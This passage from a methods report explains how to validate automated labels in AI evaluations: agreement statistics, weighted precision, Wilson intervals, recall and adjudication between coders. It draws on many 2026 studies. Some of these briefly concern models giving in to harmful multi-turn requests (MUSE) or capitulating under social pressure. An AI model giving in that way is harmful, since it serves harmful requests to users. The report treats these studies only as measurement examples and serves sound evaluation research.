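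Real coders may behave differently on an enriched sample. The extra refusals could be unusually clear, or coders who notice that refusals are common could become quicker to spot them. But even if coders behave the same way, the higher share of refusals can raise alpha past both conventional thresholds.

Teams often have to enrich a sample to study a rare class, but the advice on sampling is mixed. Hayes and Krippendorff call for a random or nearly random sample of the data whose reliability is in question. Krippendorff, in *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, calls for a sample large enough to represent the diversity of the material. ATLAS.ti's manual recommends a representative sample and adds a rule of thumb that each code should occur often enough to produce at least five agreements by chance. That would take 20 responses for a class with half the labels and about 1,000 for a class with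 7% of them.

*Same violence, different answer* (Chang, Estradé Albiol and Vergés Bosch, 2026) tested whether AI assistants would write an apology letter for a woman whose partner wanted to track her location. Human coders labelled 542 of the 3,528 responses, and weighted kappa between the automated labels and the human consensus was 0.91 for the outcome. The paper discloses that this sample deliberately included extra cases of the rarer outcomes, so kappa in the full data could be different.

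One remedy is to draw part of the sample at random and calculate alpha on that part alone, then use the enriched part to examine the rare class. Another is to weight the enriched responses back to their share of the full data. Either way, a team should report the number of labels in each class alongside alpha.

### What studies reported in 2026

Many studies in 2026 switched to AC1, or to AC2, its version for ordered classes, and most gave the critics' reason. *Generating Clinical Vignettes that Preserve Cognitive Formulations* (2026) preferred them because they don't drop on unbalanced items as kappa and alpha do. *PrivDev* (2026), which maps types of personal data found in software to a standard vocabulary, left alpha out of its pass mark and used AC2, AC1 and raw agreement. All three can be high when coders agree only on the common class, so a pass is weak evidence of agreement on the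 rare ones.

*AnyGroundBench* (2026), a benchmark for locating events and objects in video, had a second annotator repeat its quality checks, most of which ended in "acceptable". For its animal videos, it reports 90% agreement and an AC1 of 0.885, the same figures as in the rare-class example. If these figures were exact, alpha would be about 0.24, but rounding leaves a wide margin. *AnyGroundBench* describes its quality decisions as highly reliable, which may be true of the acceptances, but the two figures don't show that the annotators agreed about which items to reject.

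A more extreme case comes from *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), which collects reports of AI harms from social media. Two annotators checked samples from each stage of its pipeline and judged nearly everything correct. In some samples, one of them labeled every item "correct", and kappa was exactly 0.000. The paper calls this deflation and relies on AC1 and raw agreement, which stayed high. But an annotator who gives every item the same label may be right each time or may not be paying attention, and the labels would be the same in both cases. A kappa of zero doesn't mean the annotator was wrong, but it accurately reflects that the labels provide no evidence of that person's ability to spot a mistake.

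Agreement figures are easier to judge when a study also reports prevalence. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) had three experts label 200 responses. It used AC1 as its main measure and also reported raw agreement, two versions of kappa and the share of positive labels.

| What the experts judged | Positive labels | Raw agreement | AC1 | Mean Cohen's kappa |
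|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the model refuse? | 5.2% | 97.3% | 0.97 | 0.72 |
| Did it answer in the language of the prompt? | 99.3% | 99.0% | 0.99 | 0.16 |
| Did it advance the official narrative? | 31.3% | 65.0% | 0.39 | 0.32 |

The first two rows have similar AC1 values, but only the refusal labels have been shown to be fairly reliable. Judging by the percentages, when one expert saw a refusal, another did too about 74% of the time. Only about four of the 600 language labels recorded a switch, too few to tell us much about whether the experts would notice one. Agreement in the third row, the study's main outcome, is weak on every measure.

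Other studies report agreement for each class. "Positive agreement" is the chance that, when one coder gives a label, the other gives it too. In the rare-class example, it is 4/14 (29%) for refusals and 176/186 (95%) for compliances. These figures show more directly than either 0.236 or 0.885 that the problem is with refusals. Reidsma and Carletta point out that Krippendorff has recommended checking reliability class by class since 1980.

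In *Informal learning emerges in everyday human–LLM interaction*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of learning in 128,569 conversations with chatbots. The deepest kind of engagement appeared in only 4.9% of users' messages. Because labels like this were sparse, they reported F1, AC1 and the Matthews correlation for every label. The Matthews correlation is high only when both classes are labelled well. *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (2026) measured agreement with AC1 but also counted the relevant papers that each LLM wrongly excluded, since two LLMs with similar F1 scores can miss very different numbers of relevant papers.

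In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), two coders applied ten yes-or-no codes to all 1,482 posts in a study of the #Keep4o backlash. Average agreement was 94.9% and average AC1 was 0.93, while alpha and kappa were both about 0.51. The paper treats AC1 as the better guide for its rarest codes. It also reports precision, recall and positive agreement for the positive class of each code, so readers who prefer alpha can see which codes to trust.

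## How is precision estimated for each class?

Alpha says nothing about the automated labels themselves. To find out how far to trust those, a team calculates precision, the share of a class's automated labels that the reference labels confirm. (The next section covers how two coders arrive at one reference label.)

### Sampling by automated label

With a simple random sample, coders spend most of their time on the common classes. In the running example, the precision of 0.60 for "partly complied" came from only 20 responses, so the true figure could plausibly be from 0.39 to 0.78. If the team had drawn 100 "partly complied" responses and confirmed 60, the range would have been 0.50 to 0.69.

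Many teams therefore stratify by automated label, drawing a set number of responses from each one. They can do this because the automated labels are complete before the coders start. They can't stratify by reference label because the coders haven't produced those labels yet.

*Competing for a Finite Pool of Attention in Social Media?* (2026) examines how a new conflict between Iran, the United States and Israel changed what people reposted on the social network Bluesky. An LLM sorted posts into five topics. Posts about the three conflicts were relatively rare, so the study drew its validation sample by label. One person coded 239 posts without seeing the LLM's labels.

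| LLM's label | Precision | 95% interval | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran–US–Israel | 0.87 | 0.73–0.94 | 5 of 38 |
| Russia–Ukraine | 0.96 | 0.86–0.99 | 2 of 49 |
| Other political | 0.97 | 0.89–0.99 | 2 of 61 |
| Non-political | 0.97 | 0.87–1.00 | 1 of 39 |
| Israel–Palestine | 1.00 | 0.93–1.00 | 0 of 52 |

A sample like this has a different mix of labels from the full data, so its raw share of correct labels can be misleading. In the running example, 100 responses from each label would contain on average 90, 60 and 90 correct labels, or 80% overall, while about 87% of the labels in the full data are correct. The sample figure is lower because "partly complied", the class with the highest error rate, makes up a third of the sample but only a tenth of the data.

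The gap can be larger when a team looks for hard cases. *Who Gets Counted?* (2026) tested tools that guess people's race from their names, and sampled extra authors from groups defined by the labels two of the tools had given them. Claude Haiku and WRU, a statistical tool, both labelled 101 of the sampled authors. Haiku was right about 90.1% of these authors, or 97.5% after weighting to the full list. WRU was right about 80.2%, or 94.5% after weighting. Readers need to know which figure they are looking at, because the unweighted figures describe performance on hard names and the weighted ones describe performance across the list, for authors whom both tools can label.

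For the Bluesky posts, weighting gives an overall accuracy of 97.1%. That figure depends mostly on the two common classes, so it is a poor measure of accuracy on the Iran–US–Israel label, which matters most to the study and has the lowest precision of the five labels.

Choosing responses by an LLM's label can also inflate agreement with that LLM. *The As-If Machine* (2026), a study of AI-written scenarios about policy risks, therefore chose 100 of its 200 validation responses using labels from a draft prompt and drew the other 100 at random. The random half has the same mix of classes as the full data, but each coder found only 9 to 13 positive cases in it, too few for a precise estimate.

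### The formula for weighted precision

If the labels are the only strata, a team can estimate precision for a single class without weights, because every response with that label had the same chance of selection. The team needs weights if it divides a label further, for instance by model, and codes a larger share of some groups than of others. This is common in AI evaluations, which usually compare several models.

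Weighted precision multiplies the precision in each stratum by that stratum's share of the label in the full data, and adds up the results:

weighted precision = Σ (N(h) / N) × (c(h) / n(h))

Here N(h) is the number of responses in stratum h that have the label, N is the total with the label across all strata, n(h) is the number coded in stratum h, and c(h) is the number of those that were correct.

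Suppose the automated labeller marks 1,000 responses as "refused", 900 from model A and 100 from model B. The coders check 50 of these from each model.

| | Model A | Model B | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled "refused" | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Share of the label | 0.90 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Coded | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Correct | 48 | 30 | 78 |
| Share correct | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.78 |

The raw precision is 78/100, or 0.78. The weighted precision is much higher:

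0.90 × 0.96 + 0.10 × 0.60 = 0.924

Weighting each coded response by the number of responses it represents gives the same answer as the formula. The coders read one in 18 of model A's refusals and one in two of model B's, so each coded response from model A counts as 18 and each one from model B counts as 2. The correct ones then represent 48 × 18 + 30 × 2 = 924 of the 1,000. Statisticians call this inverse-probability weighting.

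The standard error of the estimate combines the uncertainty in each stratum, with the shares squared:

√(0.90² × 0.96 × 0.04 / 50 + 0.10² × 0.60 × 0.40 / 50) = 0.026

The true weighted precision is therefore probably between about 0.87 and 0.97. More than 90% of the variance comes from model A, because so many of the responses with this label come from it. Even so, coding 90 responses from model A and 10 from model B would have reduced the standard error only from 0.026 to 0.024, and would have left the team just 10 responses from which to judge model B.

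Those 50 responses from model B are worth having because they show that only 60% of its "refused" labels are right, which can't be seen from the weighted figure. If the team published a count of refusals for each model, model A's 900 would include about 864 real ones and model B's 100 only about 60. A comparison between the models would then be wrong by far more than a precision of 0.924 suggests. The label as a whole would still pass a threshold of 0.90 if the team had decided that the estimate, and not its lower bound, must pass (a later section discusses that choice). Weighted precision measures the share of all 1,000 labels that are right, so a team that compares models should print the precision for each model beside it.

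### The other "weighted precision"

Software libraries use the same term differently. In the Python library scikit-learn, the "weighted" option of *precision_recall_fscore_support* calculates precision for each class and then averages the results. It weights each class by its number of true instances, which here means its number of reference labels.

For the running example, the library's weighted precision is (113 × 0.90 + 26 × 0.60 + 61 × 0.90) / 200, or 0.86. That figure alone doesn't show that two in five "partly complied" labels were wrong.

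The average can also hide good precision in one class. In the library's example, a classifier labels six animals, with a precision of 0.67 for cats and zero for both dogs and pigs. The weighted average is 0.22, which doesn't show that most of the "cat" labels were right.

Precision can vary widely between classes. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) tested a classifier that sorts security incident reports into risk categories. Its precision ranged from 93% for one category to 13% for another, so an average across categories would not be a reliable estimate for either.

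Weighted precision in this report combines strata within one class, while the library's version combines classes. The library can also calculate the first kind if the user turns averaging off and uses the function's sample_weight setting to supply the number of responses that each coded response stands for (18 or 2 in the example above). When a paper reports "weighted precision" without a formula, it's worth checking whether it gives one figure per class or a single figure for all classes.

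### Wilson intervals for a single stratum

The usual 95% interval for a share is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed share and n is the number of coded responses. It works badly for precision, which is often close to 1 and based on few responses. If the labels on all 50 coded responses are correct, p is 1 and the interval has no width, which wrongly implies that the other 850 labels are certain to be correct too.

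Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn about this for small AI evaluations in general. In their simulations with 100 items, intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time, and the results were worse with fewer items. They recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval.

Wilson's method considers each possible value of the true precision in turn. It works out how much samples of size n would vary if that value were the true one, and keeps the value if the observed share is within 1.96 standard errors of it. The usual interval instead bases the standard error on the observed share, which is why it collapses when that share is 1. The ends of the Wilson interval are:

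(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96 for a 95% interval.

| Correct labels | Precision | Usual interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 of 20 | 0.60 | 0.39–0.81 | 0.39–0.78 |
| 30 of 50 | 0.60 | 0.46–0.74 | 0.46–0.72 |
| 48 of 50 | 0.96 | 0.91–1.01 | 0.87–0.99 |
| 50 of 50 | 1.00 | 1.00–1.00 | 0.93–1.00 |

If all n labels are correct, the lower end of the interval is n/(n + 3.84). Reaching 0.90 therefore takes 35 labels, and reaching 0.95 takes 73.

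The bootstrap suits alpha but is a poor choice for precision, because its interval also shrinks to zero width when every coded label is correct. In simulations of yes-or-no data in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), 95% bootstrap intervals contained the true value 82.5% of the time on average, compared with 95.3% for Wilson intervals. With only 15 items, the figures were 69.4% for the bootstrap and 95.6% for Wilson.

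A Wilson interval applies to a single share estimated from one random sample, so it works for model A's precision or model B's, but not for the weighted combination. A team can estimate the combination's uncertainty with the standard error above or by resampling within each stratum, as the Bluesky study did. Both methods assign zero uncertainty to a stratum with no errors in its sample, so the combined interval may be too narrow if this happens in several small strata.

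### A check that found almost no errors

Żatuchin (2026), in *Forecasting Brand Mentions in LLM Answers*, asked Gemini models the same 54 shopping questions about business software in six rounds. A program searched each answer for the names and listed aliases of four brands. This produced 3,888 answer-brand pairs, and the program marked 1,461 of them as positive, meaning it had found the brand.

In November 2026, Żatuchin fixed a protocol and then drew 300 pairs, with 25 positives and 25 negatives from each round. Żatuchin coded all 300, and a colleague coded 100 of them in a different order. Neither saw the automatic labels or the other's answers.

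Żatuchin confirmed all 150 positives (Wilson interval 97.5% to 100%) and 148 of the 150 negatives (95.3% to 99.6%). Weighting each round and label by its size in the full data gave estimates of 100% for precision, 97.84% for recall and 99.17% for accuracy.

The weights don't affect precision, because no round had errors among the positives, but they do affect recall. Both errors were in one round, among 25 pairs sampled from the 404 that the program had marked as negative. That 8% error rate implies about 32 missed mentions among the 404. Weighted recall is therefore 1,461 out of about 1,493, or 97.84%, compared with 150 out of 152, or 98.7%, in the raw sample. One more error in that round would have lowered the weighted figure by about one percentage point, so its second decimal place means very little.

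Żatuchin acknowledges that these estimates assume the sampled pairs represent their strata, but that the selection also balanced languages and took no more than one pair from any answer, and the weights don't fully account for either rule. The Wilson intervals apply to the sampled groups, not to all 3,888 pairs. A separate automated search had flagged three negatives, all in Estonian, where the program might have missed an inflected form of a brand's name. Żatuchin judged one to be a real mention and was unsure about the other two. None of the three is in the 300, so the recall estimate leaves out a known miss.

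The two coders agreed on 99 of their 100 shared pairs and left the one disagreement unresolved. All the estimates are relative to the labels of Żatuchin, who founded the company that funded the study and sells this kind of measurement. This conflict of interest is less worrying than it would be for a subjective class, since anyone can check whether a name appears in a text. For the same reason, the near-perfect result is weak evidence of how well a labeller would recognise partial compliance.

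### High accuracy with low precision

A labeller can classify nearly all responses correctly and still mislabel two in five of the most important ones. *MUSE* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform for testing whether models give in to harmful requests over several turns of conversation. GPT-5.2 sorts each response into one of five classes, from compliance to non-response.

To validate these labels, Wang and colleagues sampled 140 responses, stratified by GPT-5.2's label, and deliberately oversampled the rare classes. GPT-5.2 had labelled 50 of the 140 as compliance. Precision for compliance was 0.58, which implies that the human labels matched GPT-5.2's on 29 of those 50. The 95% Wilson interval for this precision is 0.44 to 0.71.

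When Wang and colleagues weighted the sample to match the mix of labels in the full data, accuracy in separating compliance from everything else was 0.98, but precision for compliance was still 0.58. Weighting by automated label can't change precision, because the 50 responses labeled as compliance all carry the same weight, which cancels out. Both figures can be right only because compliance labels are rare. If 42% of them are wrong and only about 2% of all labels are wrong, they can't make up more than about 6% of the total.

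The 0.58 figure is more relevant to someone who wants to know how often an attack works. But some of the 21 unconfirmed labels behind it may be cases on which people would also differ, rather than mistakes by GPT-5.2. Two people who both labelled 50 of the responses had a kappa of only 0.56 on whether a response counted as compliance. Wang and colleagues place most of the uncertainty at the boundary between full and partial compliance, so they prefer a success rate that counts both, which doesn't change when a response is relabelled from one to the other.

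Precision is likely to be low when a class is rare, because false flags on a small share of the many ordinary responses can outnumber the correct flags. The same applies to the coders' labels in the rare-refusal example.

*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) reports very low precision for automated evaluators at MagicSchool, a company that makes AI tools for schools. The evaluators flag faults such as unsafe advice or answers that break off halfway. On a benchmark of 2,482 invented cases, 21 evaluators produced 4,002 flags, of which 24 were correct, a precision of 0.6%.

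The team then rewrote the instructions to flag only clear and serious faults and chose the best LLM for each evaluator. In many cases, they also had the same LLM judge a response up to five times and counted a flag only if every run agreed. The number of flags fell to 88, of which 43 were correct, so precision rose to 49%.

The team checked every flag, so it didn't need to weight the results. But the comparison has other weaknesses, most of which Rohlfs and colleagues point out. They checked the first set of flags using both fixed rules and human judgement, but the second using only human judgement, so the two percentages aren't strictly comparable. They also tuned the evaluators on the same 2,482 cases, so precision could be lower on new cases. The fall from 4,002 flags to 88 is so large that neither problem is likely to explain most of the improvement.

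The 49% is also an average over evaluators with very different precision. On manual inspection, all 30 flags for malformed or cut-off responses were right, and all 20 flags for incomplete answers were wrong. Without the flags for malformed or cut-off responses, precision would be 13 out of 58, or 22%. Separate figures for each evaluator would be more useful to an analyst deciding which flags to read.

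### Why coding only positives says nothing about recall

Precision depends only on the responses that received a label, while recall also depends on the ones that should have received it and didn't. Suppose coders check 100 responses labelled "refused" and confirm every one. They can't tell from those 100 whether the labeller found every refusal in the data or missed thousands by labelling them "complied".

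Checking a sample of positives is still popular because it takes little work, and it is enough if a study only needs to trust the cases it found. It becomes a problem when the study reports how common something is. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, used an LLM to classify how users reacted to chatbots' answers in 489,283 exchanges. If the user engaged with a claim or recommendation, the LLM labelled the reaction as accepting it, checking it (for instance by asking for a source) or challenging it. It put all other exchanges in a fourth class. By this count, users checked or challenged 28.7% of the relevant answers.

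One coder, who couldn't see the LLM's labels, then reviewed 200 exchanges from each of the three main classes and 50 from the fourth. Precision was 0.89 for checking, 0.92 for challenging and 0.81 for accepting. Biswas and Lin state that these figures don't measure recall and that, with one coder, they don't show whether people would agree on the classes.

The LLM labelled about 263,000 reactions as accepting. If 19% of those labels are wrong, about 50,000 reactions belong in another class, but the published figures don't show which one. If none of the 50,000 were checks or challenges, the LLM found nearly all of the checks and challenges in the three main classes. If all of them were, it found only about two-thirds, and their true rate would be around 40% instead of 28.7%. The precision figures of 0.89 and 0.92 are consistent with both cases.

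To estimate recall, coders must also read responses that did not receive the label and record which class each one belongs in. Biswas and Lin propose such a check for future work. Two people would independently code a sample of positives and negatives, including borderline cases such as corrections phrased as questions, and the team would publish the full table of errors.

Weights matter much more for recall than for precision, because missed cases come from large groups in which coders check only a small share of the records. In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) built scanners that read records of AI agents' test runs and flag faults in the tests themselves. The team aimed to check 25 flagged and 25 unflagged records for each benchmark.

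One scanner, which used GPT-5.4, looked for tests with unclear rules about the format of the answer. In the coded sample, it correctly flagged 14 such records and missed 6, for an unweighted recall of 0.70. The weighted recall was only 0.25 (interval 0.13 to 0.51), because each of the 6 misses represented many unflagged records that nobody had read. Precision was 0.37 with or without the weights. The reviewers could see the scanners' output while grading, so these figures may be slightly too high.

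An estimate of recall also needs many confirmed cases. Mohl and colleagues calculated that about 100 would give a usable estimate, and that if 10% of records had a given fault, they would need to read about 1,000 randomly drawn records to find that many. Stratifying by flag reduced the work, but they still had trouble reaching 100 cases, and their intervals for recall were wide.

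## How should two coders work, and what if they disagree?

Precision and recall are only as reliable as the reference labels used to calculate them. People assign those labels, and they can copy each other, lean towards an answer they have already seen, or interpret the same rule differently. A good design gives two coders the same rules and text and withholds everything else.

### Keeping the coders independent

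| Step | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| Train on responses outside the validation sample | Coders remembering the answers they agreed in training |
| Freeze the codebook before coding starts | Coders judging early and late responses by different rules |
| Hide the automated labels | Coders leaning towards the answer they are supposed to check |
| Hide which model wrote each response | Coders expecting refusals from a model known to be cautious |
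| Hide each coder's labels from the other | Coders agreeing because one copied the other |
| Shuffle the responses | Coders guessing a label from a response's place in the list |

In *The As-If Machine*, two raters wrote the codebook together and then practised on three sets of 20 responses. An LLM had marked half the responses in each set as positive, and these were included so that there would be enough positives to discuss. For each set, the raters worked alone, then compared their labels and revised the rules. After the third round they no longer disagreed about how to apply the codebook, so they froze it and drew 200 new responses for the validation.

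Some teams also set an entrance test. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of research on protecting AI systems that retrieve documents, required its 32 annotators to score at least 95% on 100 practice items, and all of them passed. This screens out careless coders, but it measures agreement with an answer key, so it can't replace alpha.

Shuffling matters most when the order could reveal the answer. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) mixes treatment and control pairs in one stream, because a coder who could tell them apart could infer the right answer for the controls. Shuffling slows coders down when each label requires a long read. In *Token Distribution versus Data Volume* (2026), a study of meeting summaries, the coders checking faithfulness received all the items about one meeting together, so they read each transcript only once. A team that does this can still shuffle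 the meetings and the items within each one.

It's also worth checking that both coders see the same text. In *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring* (2026), two people labelled the same records under identical rules, and kappa was 0.736 on the 97 that both completed. But the first coder saw at most the first 2,400 characters of each record. The two agreed on 61 of the 62 records where both had read the same text, with a kappa of 0.967. Those records were presumably shorter and may have been easier to label, but much of the disagreement probably came from the display rather than the codebook.

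Coders should have as little stake in the result as possible. *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (2026) used eight research assistants who had neither designed the prompts nor analysed the results. Two of them labelled each item without seeing the LLM's output or knowing which experimental condition the item came from. The pairs rotated between batches, so no one pair's habits could determine all the labels.

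### What changes when coders see the automated label

Correcting an automated label is quicker than coding from scratch, but it biases coders towards agreeing with the label. *An Empirical Study of Downstream Adaptation for Agent Skills* (Wu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) examined how developers modify "skills", which are reusable packages of instructions for AI agents. An LLM labelled 1,220 sets of changes. Two auditors, who could see the LLM's labels and reasons, separately reviewed 318 of these sets, noted what they would add or remove, and settled their differences by discussion.

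On the 293 records drawn at random, the LLM's precision was 95.9% and its recall was 83.9%. Wu and colleagues call the precision an upper bound because the consensus started from the LLM's own output. The recall figure is probably too high as well, since coders can easily overlook a label that nobody has suggested.

Alpha between the two auditors was 0.87, which Wu and colleagues treat as the independent estimate of reliability. It isn't fully independent, because two people who edit the same draft automatically agree on everything neither changes.

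An automated labeller can appear to agree with people better than they agree with each other. *MSI-Bench* (2026), a test of voice assistants in group conversations, reports a kappa of 0.63 between its automated judge and the annotators, but 0.56 among the annotators, and concludes that the judge was statistically indistinguishable from an additional annotator. But the annotators had seen the judge's textual evidence before they voted, which may have made them more likely to agree with its verdict.

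*Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026) used an automated judge to decide whether later papers matched an LLM's predictions. After a first study with reconciled labels, eight annotators did a second one without seeing the judge's output. The judge's precision in the blind study was only 0.456, which the paper describes as a large change from the first. Blinding may not fully explain the change, because the annotators had only brief instructions while the judge had a detailed rubric with examples. Alpha was 0.144 on the 30 pairs that at least two people had labelled, so 0.456 isn't a reliable estimate either. Hiding the automated labels doesn't stop annotators from interpreting the instructions differently.

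Coders who don't see the automated labels can still have influenced the labeller. In *The As-If Machine*, neither rater saw the LLM's labels, but Rater A had adapted the codebook into the LLM's prompt. Kappa was 0.91 between the LLM and Rater A, 0.80 between the LLM and Rater B, and 0.83 between the two raters.

In the published counts, the raters differed on 15 of the 200 responses, and the LLM's label matched Rater A's on 12 of them. The LLM marked 61 responses as positive, of which Rater A confirmed 58 and Rater B 53. Its precision in the sample was 0.95 against Rater A and 0.87 against Rater B, so whether it met a threshold of 0.90 would have depended on the choice of rater.

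This doesn't prove that writing the prompt caused the difference, since Rater B may have applied the codebook less consistently. The gap was also smaller on the 100 responses drawn at random (0.71 and 0.66), where both intervals were wide. A team can avoid the question by having someone other than the coders write the prompt. If that isn't possible, it can report the labeller's agreement with each coder separately, as *The As-If Machine* does.

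### How many responses should both coders label?

With full double coding, both people label every response in the validation sample. In *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), a benchmark of advice from LLMs, both authors scored all 4,134 responses, an unusually large number for this method. With partial overlap, one person codes the whole sample and the other codes part of it. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), one expert labelled 320 responses and a second labelled 100 of them, blind to the first expert's labels and the LLM's. Kappa between the two experts was 0.58. The other 220 reference labels come from the first expert alone, so it is unknown which of them the second would have disputed.

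Partial overlap makes sense when coders are scarce. *Vintage Code, Modern Judges* (Fandina, Amram and colleagues, 2025) describes an acute shortage of experts in old programming languages such as COBOL and proposes a way to assess automated judges with few human labels.

*When Empathy Misses the Goal* recommends an overlap of at least 20% for anyone extending its benchmark. A percentage is a poor guide, however, because the uncertainty in alpha depends on the number of responses that both coders label. An overlap of 20% would be 827 responses in that study but 40 in a sample of 200. If two coders agreed on 90% of 40 responses split evenly between two classes, alpha would be about 0.80, with an interval from about 0.60 to 0.95, so the team couldn't tell whether it had met either conventional threshold.

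*Beyond Social Pressure* had human labels for 152 responses, but only 30 had labels from two people. The two coders agreed on whether the model had capitulated in 21 of those 30, and the kappa of 0.395 mentioned earlier comes from these labels. A rough 95% interval for kappa runs from 0.06 to 0.73, so their agreement may have been barely better than chance or fairly good. If both had coded all 152 responses and agreed at the same rate, the interval would have run from about 0.25 to 0.54.

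The study also shows why agreement figures should be compared on the same responses. Kappa between the labeller and the human labels was 0.514 on all 152 responses, which would suggest that the labeller agreed with people much better than people agreed with each other. On the 30 shared responses, the difference was small.

The overlap should be a random part of the sample. In *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (2026), one of three annotators labelled only 184 of 1,677 items. This annotator's agreement with the other two was roughly five times as high on those 184 items as on the full set. Part of the increase came from leaving out the items this annotator had left blank, but the other two also agreed with each other more on the 184. The paper reports that the two effects can't be separated, so it doesn't present the higher figures as corrected agreement. It also helps if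 coders don't know which responses are shared, since they might take more care over those.

More elaborate statistics still need enough labels per response. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) offers a test of whether an LLM can replace a human annotator, and the test works even if different people label different items. But it needs at least three human labels per item, so it doesn't work with only two coders.

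### Two coders have no majority

Two coders can tie on a yes-or-no question, whereas three, as in *CheckerBench*, always produce a majority. Suppose an automated labeller marks 100 responses as "refused" and two coders check them all. Both confirm 84, only coder A confirms 6, only coder B confirms 4, and neither confirms the remaining 6.

| Rule for the reference label | Confirmed | Precision | Threshold of 0.90 |
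|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A decides | 90 of 100 | 0.90 | Met |
| Coder B decides | 88 of 100 | 0.88 | Missed |
| Both must agree | 84 of 100 | 0.84 | Missed |
| Either is enough | 94 of 100 | 0.94 | Met |
| Leave out the split responses | 84 of 90 | 0.93 | Met |

The coders agreed on 90 of the 100 responses, and neither did anything wrong. But a team that chose its rule after seeing these numbers could report either a pass or a miss.

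The gap between "both must agree" and "either is enough" always equals the share of these responses on which the coders disagree, here 10 percentage points. If the threshold lies within that gap, the result depends on how the team resolves those disagreements. Sampling adds further uncertainty. The Wilson interval is 0.76 to 0.90 under "both must agree" and 0.88 to 0.97 under "either is enough".

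### Asking a third person

If an adjudicator reads only the 10 responses the coders disagreed on, precision can end up anywhere from 0.84 to 0.94, and it reaches 0.90 only if the adjudicator calls at least 6 of them refusals. The adjudicator shouldn't see the automated label or know which coder gave which answer, so that the decision stays independent. In *Protection Is Not One Event*, the third reviewer was always someone outside the original pair.

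When two coders disagree and a third person decides, the resulting reference labels are likely to be the least accurate. In *SemEval-2026 Task 4* (2026), a competition on judging how similar stories are, two annotators agreed on 831 cases and disagreed on 406. The paper estimates that each annotator was right 78% of the time. If two such annotators chose independently between two answers, both would be right in 61% of cases and both wrong in 5%, so a label they agreed on would be right about 93% of the time. The paper's own figure is almost 92%, because it allows for a bias towards one answer position. When the two disagree, the third person is right only 78% of the time.

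The calculation assumes that every case is equally hard. Split cases are usually harder than average, so even 78% may be too high for them. In the refusal example, those cases determine whether the label passes.

Which responses go to the adjudicator also matters. In *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring*, a third person who couldn't see any of the labels settled the 15 of 98 records on which the two coders and the automated classifier weren't unanimous. If the coders agreed with each other and only the classifier differed, the third person could overrule them in the classifier's favour. But if both coders had made the same mistake as the classifier, nobody would have looked again. The paper acknowledges that its reference labels are therefore not independent of the classifier. Sending the adjudicator only the records on which the coders disagree avoids this problem.

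### Discussing until the coders agree

Discussion is good at fixing slips. If one coder missed the line where the model gives the instructions after all, the other can point to it. But when coders disagree over a matter of judgement, the more senior or more stubborn one may win. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* tries to limit this with a written procedure. If two scores differ by at least two points, both raters reread the scenario's criteria, exchange written reasons and record why they chose the final score. One-point differences don't trigger a discussion, which saves time but would be a problem if the main result depended on them.

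Coders may have many disagreements to discuss. In *PatchLens* (2026), two coders applied 23 codes to 183 open-ended answers and had to resolve differences on 107 of them. During these discussions they created a new code without defining it in the codebook, used it once, and later merged it into another code. This did little harm, but it shows that discussing labels can lead coders to change the coding rules.

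In *CUA-SWE* (2026), which tests AI agents on visual software tasks, two reviewers coded 32 of the agents' runs. Adjudication of 110 fields on which they differed changed the first reviewer's label (the primary annotation) in 17. These counts are consistent with the first reviewer having been right about most of the other 93, but also with a process that favoured the labels already in place.

### Requiring both coders to agree

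A strict rule settles disagreements between coders without a meeting or a third person. Li, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Use for Mental Health*, checked 162 labelled instances from 100 social media posts and counted an LLM's label as correct only if both researchers agreed with it.

Under this rule, a response the coders disagree on gets no reference label. It counts as a false refusal if the labeller marked it "refused" and as a missed refusal if the labeller marked it "complied". Precision and recall are then both the lowest that any way of resolving the disagreements could produce, so the rule suits a team that wants a cautious figure.

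A similar-sounding rule, which sets the reference label to "refused" only when both coders say so, is less cautious. Precision in the example is still 0.84, but if the coders disagree about a response that the labeller marked "complied", it no longer counts as a missed refusal, so recall may look too high.

### Reporting the range

The remaining option is to publish the lowest and highest precision, 0.84 and 0.94, with the four counts behind them. If both had been above 0.90, the label would have passed under any rule. Żatuchin's brand-mention study could leave its one disagreement unresolved because it affected only one of 100 shared pairs. In the refusal example, the range includes the 0.90 threshold, so the team also needs a rule chosen before coding.

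A range also reveals gaps in the rules that a forced decision would hide. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, point out that the criteria often allow more than one valid reading of an item, yet the usual practice reduces several human ratings to a single label. For example, if the codebook doesn't cover a response that opens with an apology and then gives half the instructions, two coders can label it differently without either being wrong.

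Having a third person adjudicate disagreements and also reporting the range seems best for most teams. This gives each response one reference label and lets readers see how much depended on the adjudicator.

Responses on which the coders agree can also show whether an automated labeller tends to be too lenient or too strict. *Token Distribution versus Data Volume* had two people check an automated judge's decisions on 741 facts from meeting summaries. Where both people gave the same answer and the judge gave another, the judge had been too lenient in 84 cases and too strict in 9. Individual quirks can't easily explain such a lopsided result. But this analysis leaves out the hard cases, so it shouldn't replace the precision figure for all the responses.

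### Alpha comes from the original codes

Alpha has to be calculated from the codes made before adjudication, as the six-step procedure requires. *BAIT* (2026), a benchmark of bias triggers in news articles, follows this rule so that its agreement figures reflect the difficulty of the task.

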